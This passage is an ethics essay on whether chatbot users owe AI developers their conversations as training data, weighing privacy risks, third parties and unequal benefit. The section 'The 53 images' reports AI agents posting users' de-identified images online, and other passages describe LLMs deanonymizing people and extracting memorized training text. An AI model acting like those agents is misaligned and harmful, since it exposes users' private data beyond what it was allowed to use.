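It is difficult to train a model to be better aligned without also changing its capabilities. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on users' complaints, they were mainly trying to make it follow instructions and suit users better, but its scores for knowledge, math and coding also rose. Qwen3-4B's math and coding score fell. These side effects were small and mixed, so the study is only indirect evidence that the two kinds of training are inseparable. Jin and colleagues' results also support this, because a method for learning from feedback will teach a model whatever the feedback contains. They used essentially the same method to learn from users'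 complaints and from simulated corrections in mathematics, and the corrections made the model better at reasoning about science as well.

A company could limit the overlap by selecting conversations about a particular danger, such as overdoses, and measuring the model's general abilities before and after training. It could also use the conversations only to train a separate classifier that detects dangerous requests. These measures would restrict how the company uses a conversation, but general skills could still improve. A model that gets better at detecting ambiguity in medical questions may also get better at detecting it in office instructions.

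Testing is easier to separate from other uses. A company can store conversations where its training programs can't reach them, replay them with each new model and keep a record of who used them. The results may still help it commercially, since a product with fewer faults is easier to sell, and engineers may use what they learn to improve the model in other ways. But the conversations never become training material. The main obstacle is the company's choice of settings. OpenAI's replay study used conversations from users who had allowed their data to improve its models, so refusing training also meant being left out of the tests. Someone who wanted to help only with the tests would need a separate setting.

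## What does contributing cost users and the people they talk about?

Even if a company keeps a conversation only for testing, employees may read it, thieves may copy it and courts may demand it. The simple argument for a duty assumed that contributing is only a small burden on each user. Writers on health data have used that premise in a separate argument, which doesn't depend on anyone having benefited from other people's data.

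### The low-risk, high-benefit argument

The argument starts from beneficence, the principle that people should promote one another's welfare. As Müller sets it out, people have a duty to benefit others when the risks of doing so are bearable. Medical research benefits society and needs health records, and sharing a record carries little risk, so people ought to share their records.

To show that the risk is low, Porsdam Mann and colleagues compared it with the risk of a traffic injury. By Müller's account, they put an American's risk of suffering a health data breach between 2009 and 2016 at about 0.02 percent, and the risk of a traffic injury in 2009 at about 0.7 percent, 35 times as high. Most people accept the danger of driving to work, so it seems unreasonable to refuse a much smaller risk when other people's health is at stake.

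The comparison is less reliable than it looks. The traffic figure covers a single year. Ploug takes the breach figure to be annual too, in which case the risk over the eight years was about 0.16 percent. Ploug also describes it as covering breaches at health care providers, which would leave out breaches at insurers, though these expose patients' details too. In 2015 hackers took personal data on nearly 79 million people, about a quarter of the US population, from the health insurer Anthem.

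A small risk can also produce many victims. If a billion people each ran a 0.02 percent risk, about 200,000 of them would suffer a breach. The rate comes from American health records, so this figure illustrates scale and is not an estimate for chatbots. The total doesn't make the risk to any one person unreasonable. It matters more to a company or legislature, which is responsible for all 200,000, than to a user deciding about her own chats.

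Two of Müller's objections do bear on the individual. First, an average doesn't show who is most at risk. People are more exposed if their records sit in several databases or their hospitals have poor security. Second, the probability of harm doesn't measure how bad the harm is. A leaked record may cause embarrassment, or it may lead to blackmail or the loss of a job. A rejected applicant can rarely prove that an employer saw her diagnosis.

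The average loss is a poor guide to how much each user loses. In the thousand-user example, each user lost 1 unit by contributing and received 3 if everyone took part. Suppose instead that 990 users lose 0.1 each and the other ten lose 90 each, perhaps because they are undocumented immigrants or are hiding from a violent partner. The average loss is still about 1, but after receiving the 3 units, 990 users gain 2.9 each and ten lose 87 each. Those ten owe nothing on Cullity's account of fair play, which says a person owes a contribution only if she still gains on balance after contributing. A company can't easily identify them, because they are often trying to conceal what makes them vulnerable.

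Breach statistics don't include some of the worst harms. Müller cites the historians Seltzer and Anderson, who found that governments persecuting a population have most often used data on ethnicity, religion, country of birth and native language. Chatbot users reveal all of these in passing. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a future government will misuse today's archives, and a comparison with traffic injuries leaves out this risk.

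Müller concludes that the argument can support a duty only for projects that prove their risks are low. They must make reidentification improbable, keep their security up to date, use no more data than they need and avoid building tools that others could easily use against individuals or groups. He thinks few medical projects meet all four conditions. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would struggle to meet the last two, because it collects conversations before knowing which will be useful and sells a tool that people can use for almost anything.

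### Who reads the chats

People who turn training off still run some risk by using a chatbot, so only the additional risk from contributing counts against a duty to contribute. Human review is one source of that additional risk. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents showing that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts and rate the replies. Some contractors see entire conversations. The work is partly aimed at alignment, since the contractors train ChatGPT to flatter people less and to stop presenting itself as human.

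The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that a summary of the chatbot's memories of the user can also appear above the prompt. The summary sometimes indicates what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they may live. A contractor judging the reply about a dangerous dose might therefore learn things that the woman left out of that conversation. According to OpenAI's page on its Privacy Filter, the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. These matter because an unusual detail narrows the search for a person more than a common one does.

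If a contractor reads the woman's chat, rates it and forgets it, she may never know, and nothing in her life changes. Some people would call that harmless, but others would feel wronged, as they would if a stranger read their diary and put it back. Her expectations matter here, and someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that two users have since filed, alleging that OpenAI misled them about this.

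People may still read a user's conversations after the user turns off training, because OpenAI also uses human reviewers to look for policy violations, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

### Breaches and court orders

Thieves can steal data by breaking into any one place that stores it, including a supplier's systems. In 2025 attackers breached Mixpanel, which analyzed traffic on OpenAI's site for software developers. They obtained names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI confirms major data breach exposing users names email addresses and more*. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) at first named only developers as victims. OpenAI later clarified that the breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, who had logged in to the developer site or submitted help requests.

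Those users were exposed whether or not they let OpenAI train on their chats. Contributing adds to the risk mainly because the chats are stored for longer. Anthropic keeps chats for up to 30 days if the user doesn't allow training and up to five years if they do, so a thief or a court would have about 60 times as long to obtain a contributed chat, though the chat would be de-identified.

Courts have already obtained chats on a large scale. The New York Times, the Chicago Tribune and some authors are suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission. They asked for ChatGPT conversations as evidence, and magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million, which it had drawn at random from chats held between December 2022 and November 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). OpenAI wanted to hand over only the chats that involved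 the plaintiffs' works, but district judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the entire sample in January 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

The courts considered users' privacy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied Wang. OpenAI would remove identifying details, a protective order would limit what the plaintiffs could do with the chats, and the 20 million chats were a small sample of tens of billions. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein's finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs predate a filter that OpenAI installed to stop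 ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles.

A small sample protects conversations better than it protects people. If OpenAI held 20 billion eligible chats, each had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. For someone with 500 chats, the chance that the sample included at least one was

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39,

or 39 percent. Most of those chats would be dull, and lawyers looking for copied articles have little interest in anybody's father. Still, frequent users had a fair chance of inclusion. OpenAI's exclusions covered business, education and API customers (developers who build on its models), so a consumer apparently couldn't have kept her chats out by switching off training.

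### What a model can repeat

Only training creates the risk that a model will reproduce a conversation to a stranger. A model writes one token at a time, so the chance that it repeats a passage exactly is the product of each token's probability. For a 50-token passage, that chance is about 0.6 if each token has a probability of 0.99, but less than one in a quadrillion if each has a probability of 0.5. Training on the same text repeatedly pushes these probabilities toward 1.

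Raicu recounts in *Prompt Privacy* that in 2023 Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT, some containing personal information about real people. The researchers confirmed the matches against text from the web, so the experiment didn't show ChatGPT repeating its users' conversations. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77 percent of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, though the researchers made no attempt to get around its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4 percent.

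A famous novel is close to the worst case, because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web. The woman's conversation exists once, so a model is very unlikely to reproduce it after a single pass through a huge dataset. The danger is greater for short, distinctive strings such as account numbers, and in fine-tuning, where developers use much smaller datasets and often train on them several times. An outsider would usually need to supply the right opening words, so the people best placed to extract a secret are those who already know part of it, such as a former spouse.

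Developers can reduce this risk by removing duplicates from the training data, making fewer passes over it, and checking whether the finished model completes sentences from it. For most single conversations, the model repeating the text word for word is probably a smaller threat than a person reading the stored copy.

### Finding a person without a name

Removing names leaves the combination of facts that makes someone recognizable. Suppose the father lives in a town of 3,000 people. About half are men, perhaps 1 percent of those are exactly his age, and perhaps 2 percent of men that age have Parkinson's disease. The expected number of other men who fit is

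3,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.3,

which gives roughly a 74 percent chance that nobody else in town does. His medicines, the specialist's hospital and the son who stays away narrow it further. A filter that deletes his name and phone number changes none of these figures.

Until recently, the effort of identifying someone from a text protected most people, because somebody had to read it, guess which details mattered and search for them. Language models can now do much of that with little human effort. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their work, with identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to ordinary AI models that could search the web. The models linked six of the interviews to particular scientific works, which revealed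 the works' authors and in some cases the person interviewed.

Scientists are easier to find than most people because they publish descriptions of what they do. But Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) got similar results with ordinary internet users in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They matched pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same person, such as posts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn pages. When 90 percent of the proposed matches were correct, their method found up to 68 percent of the true matches. The best method without a language model found almost none. The accounts held many posts, so the result applies better to a user's whole chat history than to a single question.

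Pictures can identify people too. Müller describes a program by Packhäuser and colleagues that matches anonymized chest X-rays to named X-rays of the same patient in other collections. If the filter missed a line of the specialist's letter, the woman's photograph of it could identify people without such a program.

Methods for re-identifying people keep improving, while stored data stays the same. A company that de-identifies a chat this year and stores it for five years has to protect it against the search tools of 2031. A user who judges the risk to be low today, and a company that assures her it is, are therefore both partly guessing.

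### The 53 images

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a leak of ChatGPT users' images, the clearest case of a cost that fell on people because their data was available for training. OpenAI counted 53 instances. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that this could mean 53 images or 53 users with several images each. The links were unlisted, so a stranger would have needed the exact address to find a picture.

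Press reports agree that the users' settings allowed training, but The Brussels Times writes that the users "had agreed" to it, whereas Mills writes that they had not opted out. Mills's wording is safer, since ChatGPT trains on consumers' chats unless they object. The images had also passed through a filter meant to break the link with their owners. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that such data may still contain identifying information and might leak in the course of a model's work (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*).

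OpenAI called the posting "not an appropriate use of this data," according to Constantin, and said it happened before the company introduced new safeguards over the summer. The company persuaded hosting companies to take down most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest. It wouldn't say when its agents had posted the images or whether AI had made them.

A defender of the low-risk argument can fairly argue that the probability of harm is low, since ChatGPT has more than 900 million users and even 53 victims would be about one in 17 million. Müller's point about severity is harder to answer, because outsiders don't know whether the pictures showed sunsets or medical letters. And if the filter keeps OpenAI from connecting an image to an account, OpenAI can't tell the owner that the image leaked. De-identification makes harm less likely, but it can also prevent victims from learning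 of the harm or doing anything about it.

### People who never agreed

The woman could have changed her settings, but her father and brother had no such option, even though her conversation describes the illness of one and the failings of the other. Much of what people ask chatbots involves someone else in this way. A husband describes his wife's drinking, a nurse pastes in a patient's notes, or a mother asks why her nine-year-old has started wetting the bed.

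People often discuss one another without permission, and nobody thinks the woman must get her brother's consent before complaining about him to a friend. It would be strange if she could ask a friend for advice but not a chatbot. In her account of privacy, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds that information remains subject to the expectations of the setting in which people shared it, so a patient's disclosure to a doctor may properly reach a nurse but not an employer. Asking for advice is a familiar reason to talk about a brother, but adding what he did to a company's training data is a new use that he had no reason to expect.

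The burden on other people weakens the case for a duty to contribute more than it weakens the case for a permission. According to the arguments from fairness, a user should bear her share of a burden, but when she contributes a conversation about her father's health, part of the burden falls on him. If he has never used a chatbot, he owes other users nothing under the principle of fair play, and she can't use his medical history to meet her own obligation, just as she couldn't use his savings.

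The objection is strongest where the user has promised confidentiality or has power over the other person. A nurse owes her patient silence, and a general duty to improve AI doesn't release her from it. A parent may make many decisions for a child, but usually for the child's good, and the nine-year-old will be an adult long before anyone can say what happened to the record. The parent's choice to share doesn't answer the objection either. Raicu describes how people found in 2025 that they could read strangers' conversations with Meta's chatbot in a public feed, some of them about medical problems. Meta replied that users had to take several steps to share a chat, but a relative whose illness appeared in one of those chats had taken none of them.

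A defender of the duty could limit it to conversations about the user alone, but that would exclude many of the conversations developers most need, because a chatbot's advice about other people can do harm that is easy to miss. A defender could instead ask companies to filter out third parties, but this is difficult because the other person is often the subject of the question. If software deleted "my brother" from the woman's chat, a reviewer would have no way to judge whether the reply was glib.

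### A duty to keep things private

In *An Ethical Duty to Protect One's Own Information Privacy?* (2013), the philosopher and legal scholar Anita Allen asks whether protecting one's own privacy is a moral duty, rather than just a choice or a matter of prudence. Most people accept that a hospital should guard its patients' secrets, and Allen asks whether the patients should too. Her case draws on the Kantian idea that people owe themselves respect. Privacy protects a person's dignity, freedom and future opportunities, and a disclosure is hard to undo. Someone who gives away intimate facts for a trivial convenience may be failing to respect herself, much as she would by neglecting her health.

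An old objection, associated with the philosopher Marcus Singer, is that nobody can owe herself a duty. Anyone who is owed a duty can waive it, so a woman who owed herself discretion could release herself whenever she liked. Kantians answer that she can't waive self-respect, because it concerns the worth she shares with every other person. Another worry is that a duty of discretion leads us to blame the wrong party. Few people can follow what happens to their data, and telling them to be more careful may excuse the companies that made it so hard to be careful. Allen's argument also allows a good deal of openness. A man who speaks publicly about his HIV to reduce stigma isn't failing to respect himself, and neither is a patient who gives her records to research after thinking about it.

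If Allen is right, users need not withhold their chats, but they have a moral reason to think before sharing them. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to share by default. A person who declines because some things should not be shared with strangers would be acting on a duty of her own, not merely looking after her own comfort.

In *Privacy as a Public Good* (2015), Joshua Fairfield and Christoph Engel appeal to duties to others, arguing that a person who is careless with data exposes other people as well as herself. Each person enjoys the whole benefit of disclosing but bears only part of the harm, so people disclose too much, even if they all value privacy equally. This reverses the charge of free riding, because the user who shares freely is relying on other people to protect everyone by keeping their conversations to themselves.

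In the thousand-user example, each contributor added 3 units of benefit and lost 1 herself, for a net gain of 2. If her contribution also harms other people by e units in total, the net gain is 2 − e. This harm is close to zero for a question about bread, but it could easily exceed 3 for a conversation that reveals a partner's HIV status. Contributing that conversation would then do more harm than good even if the user herself lost nothing.

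Fairfield and Engel see some hope, because in public goods experiments people cooperate far more than simple economic theory predicts, especially when they can talk to one another or penalize those who don't cooperate. But safer AI may be a public good too, and users can't tell from the theory alone whether to support it or privacy.

Their argument is also stronger for some exposures than for others. What some people disclose can let software guess things about those who stayed silent. Müller cites a network that Wang and Kosinski trained on 35,326 photographs to predict whether a person was gay. Critics dispute what the network had detected, but anyone could have run it on the face of someone who had contributed nothing. One person's refusal does little to prevent this. If 100 conversations are enough to teach a model what people with Parkinson's disease tend to ask, they may also be enough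 for it to guess who has the disease, in which case the 101st person protects nobody by keeping quiet. But nobody else's conversation describes how the woman's brother has treated their father, so her decision alone determines whether a company can learn from it.

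## Does unequal benefit weaken or cancel the duty?

The thousand-user example gave every user the same 3 units of benefit. In practice, some people benefit far more from AI than others, and some are worse off because of it. The table shows four hypothetical users in a system where everyone contributes and, as before, gives up 1 unit to do so.

| User | Benefit from using the system | Cost of contributing | Loss because the system exists | Net result |
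|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student whose language the chatbot handles badly | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A shopkeeper with a slow, expensive connection | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A consultant who uses it all day | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| A translator who loses clients to it | 3 | 1 | 8 | −6 |

The student, the shopkeeper and the translator could all complain that the system treats them unequally, but their complaints have different consequences.

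### Who is still bound

The student owes nothing under the principle of fair play because she doesn't benefit. Rawls required a scheme to benefit everyone involved, and Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, says the principle would be "obviously objectionable" without that condition.

The shopkeeper does gain, though much less than the consultant. Simmons considers whether it is fair to demand a full share of the work from someone who has been denied a full share of the benefits. He suggests that people may owe work in proportion to the benefits open to them. The shopkeeper would then owe a quarter as much as the consultant, or 25 conversations if the consultant owes 100. Chat histories are easy to divide this way, though some other burdens can't be.

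The consultant can't use the shopkeeper's bad luck as an excuse for not contributing. Rawls would release everyone from the duty to support a scheme that is unjust to anyone. Simmons sees no reason for this, because someone who has received a fair share has no complaint of injustice herself.

Now that the chatbot exists, the translator is better off using it to draft her letters than ignoring it. But she would be better off if there were no scheme. Cullity's account requires a net gain from the scheme as a whole, so on that account she has no duty to contribute, even though the company may not have wronged her. Businesses often lose customers to cheaper rivals without any injustice.

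The student and the translator could acquire a duty later. The student might benefit overall if the developer fixed the chatbot's mistakes in the student's language, and the translator might if somebody gave them 7 units in compensation. So their complaints defeat the duty only until these problems are fixed. The shopkeeper's complaint is instead a reason for a smaller share or a fairer distribution.

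### The trickle-down dispute in medicine

Bioethicists have debated the student's complaint. In *A Duty to Participate in Research* (2008), de Melo-Martín objected that millions of Americans have little or no access to the benefits of medical research. Ballantyne and Schaefer reply, according to Müller, that new treatments may be expensive at first and reach only the wealthy, but that their benefits eventually reach everyone.

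In their 2018 paper, Ballantyne and Schaefer accept that access to health knowledge is hugely and unjustly unequal, but deny that many people gain nothing from it. They credit sewers, clean water, fortified food and vaccines with most of the rise in life expectancy in middle- and high-income countries, and trace much of that gain to research. They also argue that contributions roughly match benefits, because a patient who receives more care leaves more records.

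Müller calls trickle-down an unproven economic thesis. High prices, intellectual property rights, poor infrastructure and a lack of medical or digital literacy can keep people from benefiting from an innovation. He concludes that a duty binding all citizens equally is unfair where they don't have equal access to the products.

Müller is right that nothing guarantees wide access. Sewers and vaccines reached poor districts largely because governments paid for them. But Ballantyne and Schaefer's proposal deals with part of his objection, since it forbids anyone to patent or commercialize the results. When they introduced the paper, Ballantyne and Schaefer wrote that they want public datasets to promote the public good and "not simply private intellectual property." The ban can't help a patient who has no clinic, but it prevents a company from pricing her out. Chatbot companies accept no such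 condition, so Müller's objection applies more strongly to them than to the research it was aimed at.

Ballantyne and Schaefer also point out that jurors must serve however little they have gained from the courts. This is a good argument for a civic duty to support public institutions, but it doesn't rest on the idea that people owe something in return for a benefit. Applying it to a company's chatbot would require a further argument that the chatbot is such an institution.

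### Who uses AI?

Access to AI is very uneven. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 27.5 percent of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South, and that the gap is growing. Usage is 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3 percent in the United States. An earlier edition, *AI Diffusion Report*, estimated that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connectivity or computing needed to use AI.

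Richer countries tend to use AI more. Anthropic found that countries with 1 percent higher GDP per person used Claude about 0.7 percent more per working-age person. If that held everywhere, a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per working-age person. But Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalyzed Anthropic's data and found that the pattern doesn't hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives.

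Language also affects how much people use AI. After adjusting for income and internet access, Microsoft still found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for training models.

Within countries, people in well-paid occupations get most of the benefit. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses samples of a million Claude conversations to measure how far AI use tilts toward the best-paid occupations, on an index where 0 means no tilt and a score near 1 means that almost all the gains go to those occupations. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Professionals make up less than 5 percent of Tanzania's workers, so most Tanzanians see little direct gain at work. The tilt fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures come from one company's chatbot,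 which has attracted an unusual number of programmers and isn't available in China, so other systems may show a different pattern.

Most people who gain nothing from chatbots don't use them, so they have no conversations to withhold. The harder cases are people who use a chatbot but get poor service. Ballantyne and Schaefer's claim that contributions match benefits can fail for them. A Lao speaker who has to ask a question three times to get a usable answer produces three times as much data as someone who gets one at once.

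### What free users receive

Many people who use chatbots for free get a great deal from them. Fan and Nguyen value the time that AI currently saves at about $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of the combined GDP of the 86 countries they studied. Spread evenly over a billion users, that would be $2,700 each. They estimate that a conversation about drug interactions, which is close to the question about the father's medicines, saves roughly an hour.

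The total is very uncertain, ranging from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion depending on how the researchers scale up from Claude to the whole market. It also includes people who pay for subscriptions. An employee's saved hour may benefit her employer more than her. The method values time at local wages, so an hour saved by a Ugandan nurse counts for much less than an hour saved by an American one, though it may matter just as much to the Ugandan nurse.

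Even so, free users get something in return for their data, and many of them gain on balance. Those who do can't make the student's complaint.

But free service isn't payment for data, because a user who turns training off gets the same chatbot. If a company did require data in exchange for free access, poorer people would have to give up their privacy for what others could buy. Medicine has a bad history with this kind of exchange. In the Hastings Center essay *Is There a Duty to Participate in Biospecimen Research?*, John Lynch writes that for much of the twentieth century researchers expected poor patients to take part in research to "pay their way." He gives the example of Henrietta Lacks, a poor African American woman whose doctors at Johns Hopkins turned a biopsy of her cancer into the first immortal cell line. Her family learned of it only years later.

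### Are businesses free riding?

Business customers benefit from other people's conversations but usually contribute none of their own. Under its 2025 terms, Anthropic asks for data from people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, including their sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code. The terms exempt Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and API customers. A freelance programmer on the Pro plan may therefore help improve a model that a larger competitor uses under a commercial contract without contributing its own sessions.

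The competitor can say that it contributes money. The debate over medical research offers some support for this. *Free Riders and Pious Sons* defends a duty to support research, but allows people to contribute time or resources instead of taking part, and societies to contribute through taxes. Ballantyne and Schaefer disagree, because research needs information about people as well as funding.

Whichever view is right should apply to everyone. The freelancer on the Pro plan also pays, and Anthropic still asks for her data. So if a fee meets the competitor's obligation, it should meet hers too, and if it doesn't, the competitor also owes data.

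Where the money goes also matters. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 users have business accounts and contribute nothing, while the other 600 contribute and each bear a burden of 1. The total benefit is 600 × 3 = 1,800, or 1.8 per user. Before any fees, contributors gain a net 0.8 each and business users gain 1.8. If each business user paid 0.6 to the contributors, the total of 240 would give each contributor 0.4, and everyone would end up with 1.2. Payments can even out the burden only if they reach the people who bear it, so a fee that funds free access closes some of the gap, while one the company keeps as profit does not.

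Confidentiality is a better defense for businesses. A hospital or law firm holds information about people who trusted it, and has no right to offer that information as its contribution. But this justifies exempting only the conversations that contain such information, and not, for example, a routine request for help with a spreadsheet formula. Consumers' chats often contain other people's secrets too. A business could also contribute in other ways, such as by reporting faults it finds in the AI, with its clients' details removed.

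The company is more to blame than a business that accepts its standard contract, because the company wrote the terms and chose to seek data from individuals while promising businesses that it wouldn't seek theirs. Someone who objects to this arrangement has a legitimate complaint about how the company divides the burden, and on Cullity's account such a complaint can make it fair to refuse to contribute.

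### Workers who train their replacements

The translator's complaint depends on whether people are really losing their jobs to AI. Fan and Nguyen cite surveys by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, where most of the firms surveyed reported no measurable impact on employment or productivity so far. They also cite Jaumotte and colleagues (2026), who found that AI reduces employment in some occupations even as wages rise.

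Young workers may be losing the most. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Other changes in the economy may account for some of the decline, but the study is consistent with the surveys, since heavy losses in a few groups may not show up in an average.

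The people who contribute the most useful conversations don't always gain from them. In another study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an AI assistant raised productivity at a customer service call center by 15 percent on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced and least skilled agents. The assistant had learned from earlier chats and appeared to pass on the best agents' methods. Those agents gained little from suggestions based on their own work, and they lost some of their advantage over newer colleagues.

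Programmers may both gain and lose. Fan and Nguyen put the time saved by a conversation about modifying software at more than three hours, among the largest savings they list. But according to The Decoder's account of a 2026 Anthropic report, the early users who benefit most are also the most exposed to disruption. Anthropic has also found that businesses using its API are more likely than consumers to hand over whole tasks to the model. A programmer who shares her sessions may therefore be helping to build a product that others will use to replace her. She can't yet know whether she will gain on balance, so it is hard to say confidently that fairness requires her to contribute.

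Refusing to contribute won't save a worker's job, because one person's sessions hardly affect what a model can do. This weakens self-protection as a reason to refuse, but not the argument that she owes nothing, which depends on how the whole scheme treats her rather than on what her refusal achieves.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and other AI leaders talk of spreading the wealth if AI creates trillions of dollars, perhaps through a guaranteed income or higher taxes on AI. If governments enacted such a plan, it could turn the translator's loss into a gain. Until then, she has only a prospect of compensation.

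### Should companies pay for the data?

A more direct remedy is to pay contributors. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argued in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* that companies treat data as capital they are free to collect, when they should treat it at least partly as the product of users' work. They thought this change would spread the gains more equally, encourage people to supply better data and ease fears of automation.

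In *Should we treat data as labor?*, Lanier and Weyl attribute the low price of data to the small number of buyers. Suppose a company can get 100 conversations by paying $1 each, but must pay everyone $2 to get 200. The second hundred would raise its bill from $100 to $400, or $3 for each extra conversation. If each conversation is worth $2.50 to the company, it will stop at 100, even though another hundred people would have accepted $2. Competition between buyers would reduce this problem. Lanier and Weyl also propose data labor unions, which could call strikes and vouch for the quality of their members' data, and suggest that regulators consider a minimum data wage.

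*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) describes similar schemes, including cooperatives whose members pool their data and negotiate over revenue or privacy, and data dividends and public trusts that would return part of the profits to the community. Actors have already bargained collectively over their voices. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) reports that the union SAG-AFTRA reached agreements with two AI voice companies after its members voted almost unanimously to authorize a strike, partly over threats to their jobs. The agreements let actors choose whether to take part and give them some say over how companies use their voices, though Pistilli and Trevelin question how much this protects them.

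*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) examined 24 major deals in which AI developers bought data and found that only seven paid the people who created it. In the other 17, the money went to intermediaries, such as Reddit, which sold its users' posts. Developers don't negotiate with individuals because each has too little data to sell. Journalists at *Le Monde*, however, secured 25 percent of the revenue through their union.

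The main objection to paying everyone is that each person's data is worth very little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of India, whose digital economy produces about 29 trillion rupees a year. A 1 percent levy would raise 290 billion rupees a year, or 203 rupees (a little over two dollars) for each of 1.43 billion people. Even a 10 percent levy would not raise enough to replace a lost income.

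Collecting the money would also be difficult. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers taxes based on developers' profits or on how much human-made data they use in training. Taxing the firms that collect data might miss the companies that profit most from it, while taxing the companies that offer AI products would leave the collectors untaxed.

Contributors may deserve something as a group even if each person's data is worth little. In the version of the thousand-user example where 100 contributions produce the whole benefit, removing any one of the 1,000 contributors would not reduce it. A company that paid each person for the difference she made would therefore pay nobody, although together they had created a benefit worth 3,000. This is a reason to pay contributors collectively, through a union or a public fund, rather than individually.

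A company would have trouble arguing that users' data is too trivial to pay for but too important to withhold. It could reply, correctly, that data matters only in bulk. But data in bulk also has a price, so the company would need to explain why contributors should give theirs away.

Paying contributors fairly would also make the duty much weaker. Someone who sells her conversations for a fair price has been compensated for her burden, so later users owe her no more than drivers owe the paid workers who built a bridge.

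### Do under-represented groups owe more?

The student whose language the chatbot handles badly may have the most to gain from contributing. Müller reports an argument by Cassell and Young that people whose groups are missing from medical data have a specific civic duty to share their records. He notes that in most cases these groups include everyone except adult white men. Ballantyne and Schaefer warn that health policy will be less responsive to disadvantaged people's needs if those people withhold their data, but don't propose a special duty.

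Better service seems to attract users. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia, which was largest in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, to models' improving ability in Asian languages. This doesn't show that users' conversations caused the improvement, but conversations could help in languages where other text is scarce.

The student's data could do more good than the consultant's, but she has benefited least from the system, so she owes the least under the principle of fair play. A special duty would require her to contribute before she gets an improvement that the consultant already enjoys. It might also put her in greater danger, since people in small or persecuted groups are often easier to identify and have more to lose.

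Lynch makes a similar objection in medicine. A duty to take part in research falls hardest on people who are often ill. Those with the least money may be afraid to refuse in case their care suffers, yet they are often the last to benefit from new treatments. He argues that researchers are primarily responsible for justice in research and must consider who benefits and who bears the burdens. Faden and her colleagues similarly assigned the job of reducing unjust inequalities to institutions rather than patients.

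The student also cannot be sure that contributing would fix the problem. Müller lists several sources of bias that do not depend on who agrees to share. For example, developers may select data according to their own preferences or test a system on badly chosen cases.

She may still want to contribute for the sake of other people who speak her language, and that would be generous. But the company can offer to pay her instead of telling her that she owes it her data. Her conversations are scarce, so the objection that one person's data is worth almost nothing doesn't apply to her.

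## When is refusing justified, and what terms would make the request fair?

Some people refuse for reasons that neither payment nor better privacy would remove. A worker whom researchers call Katie used to label images on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One task was to tag photographs of border crossings. She realized that her labels might serve a purpose she opposed and stopped.

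### Objecting to the purpose

For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. The paper calls someone a "reluctant data contributor" if they would withdraw their data from AI training if they knew about it and could. Sabrina, who moderates an online community for free, fits this description. She knows that AI companies train on the community's posts, and her only way to stop contributing is to leave. The study recruited people with direct experience of AI, so it can't show how common such reluctance is among chatbot users.

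Chatbot users are usually better off than Sabrina, because they can turn training off and keep using the product. But Katie at least saw the photographs, whereas nobody tells chatbot users which task their conversations will serve, so they can't identify a task they would object to. Falen, who labels therapy sessions for a mental health company, had more control than any of them. She knew the purpose and supported it, and she could decline a session that was too distressing.

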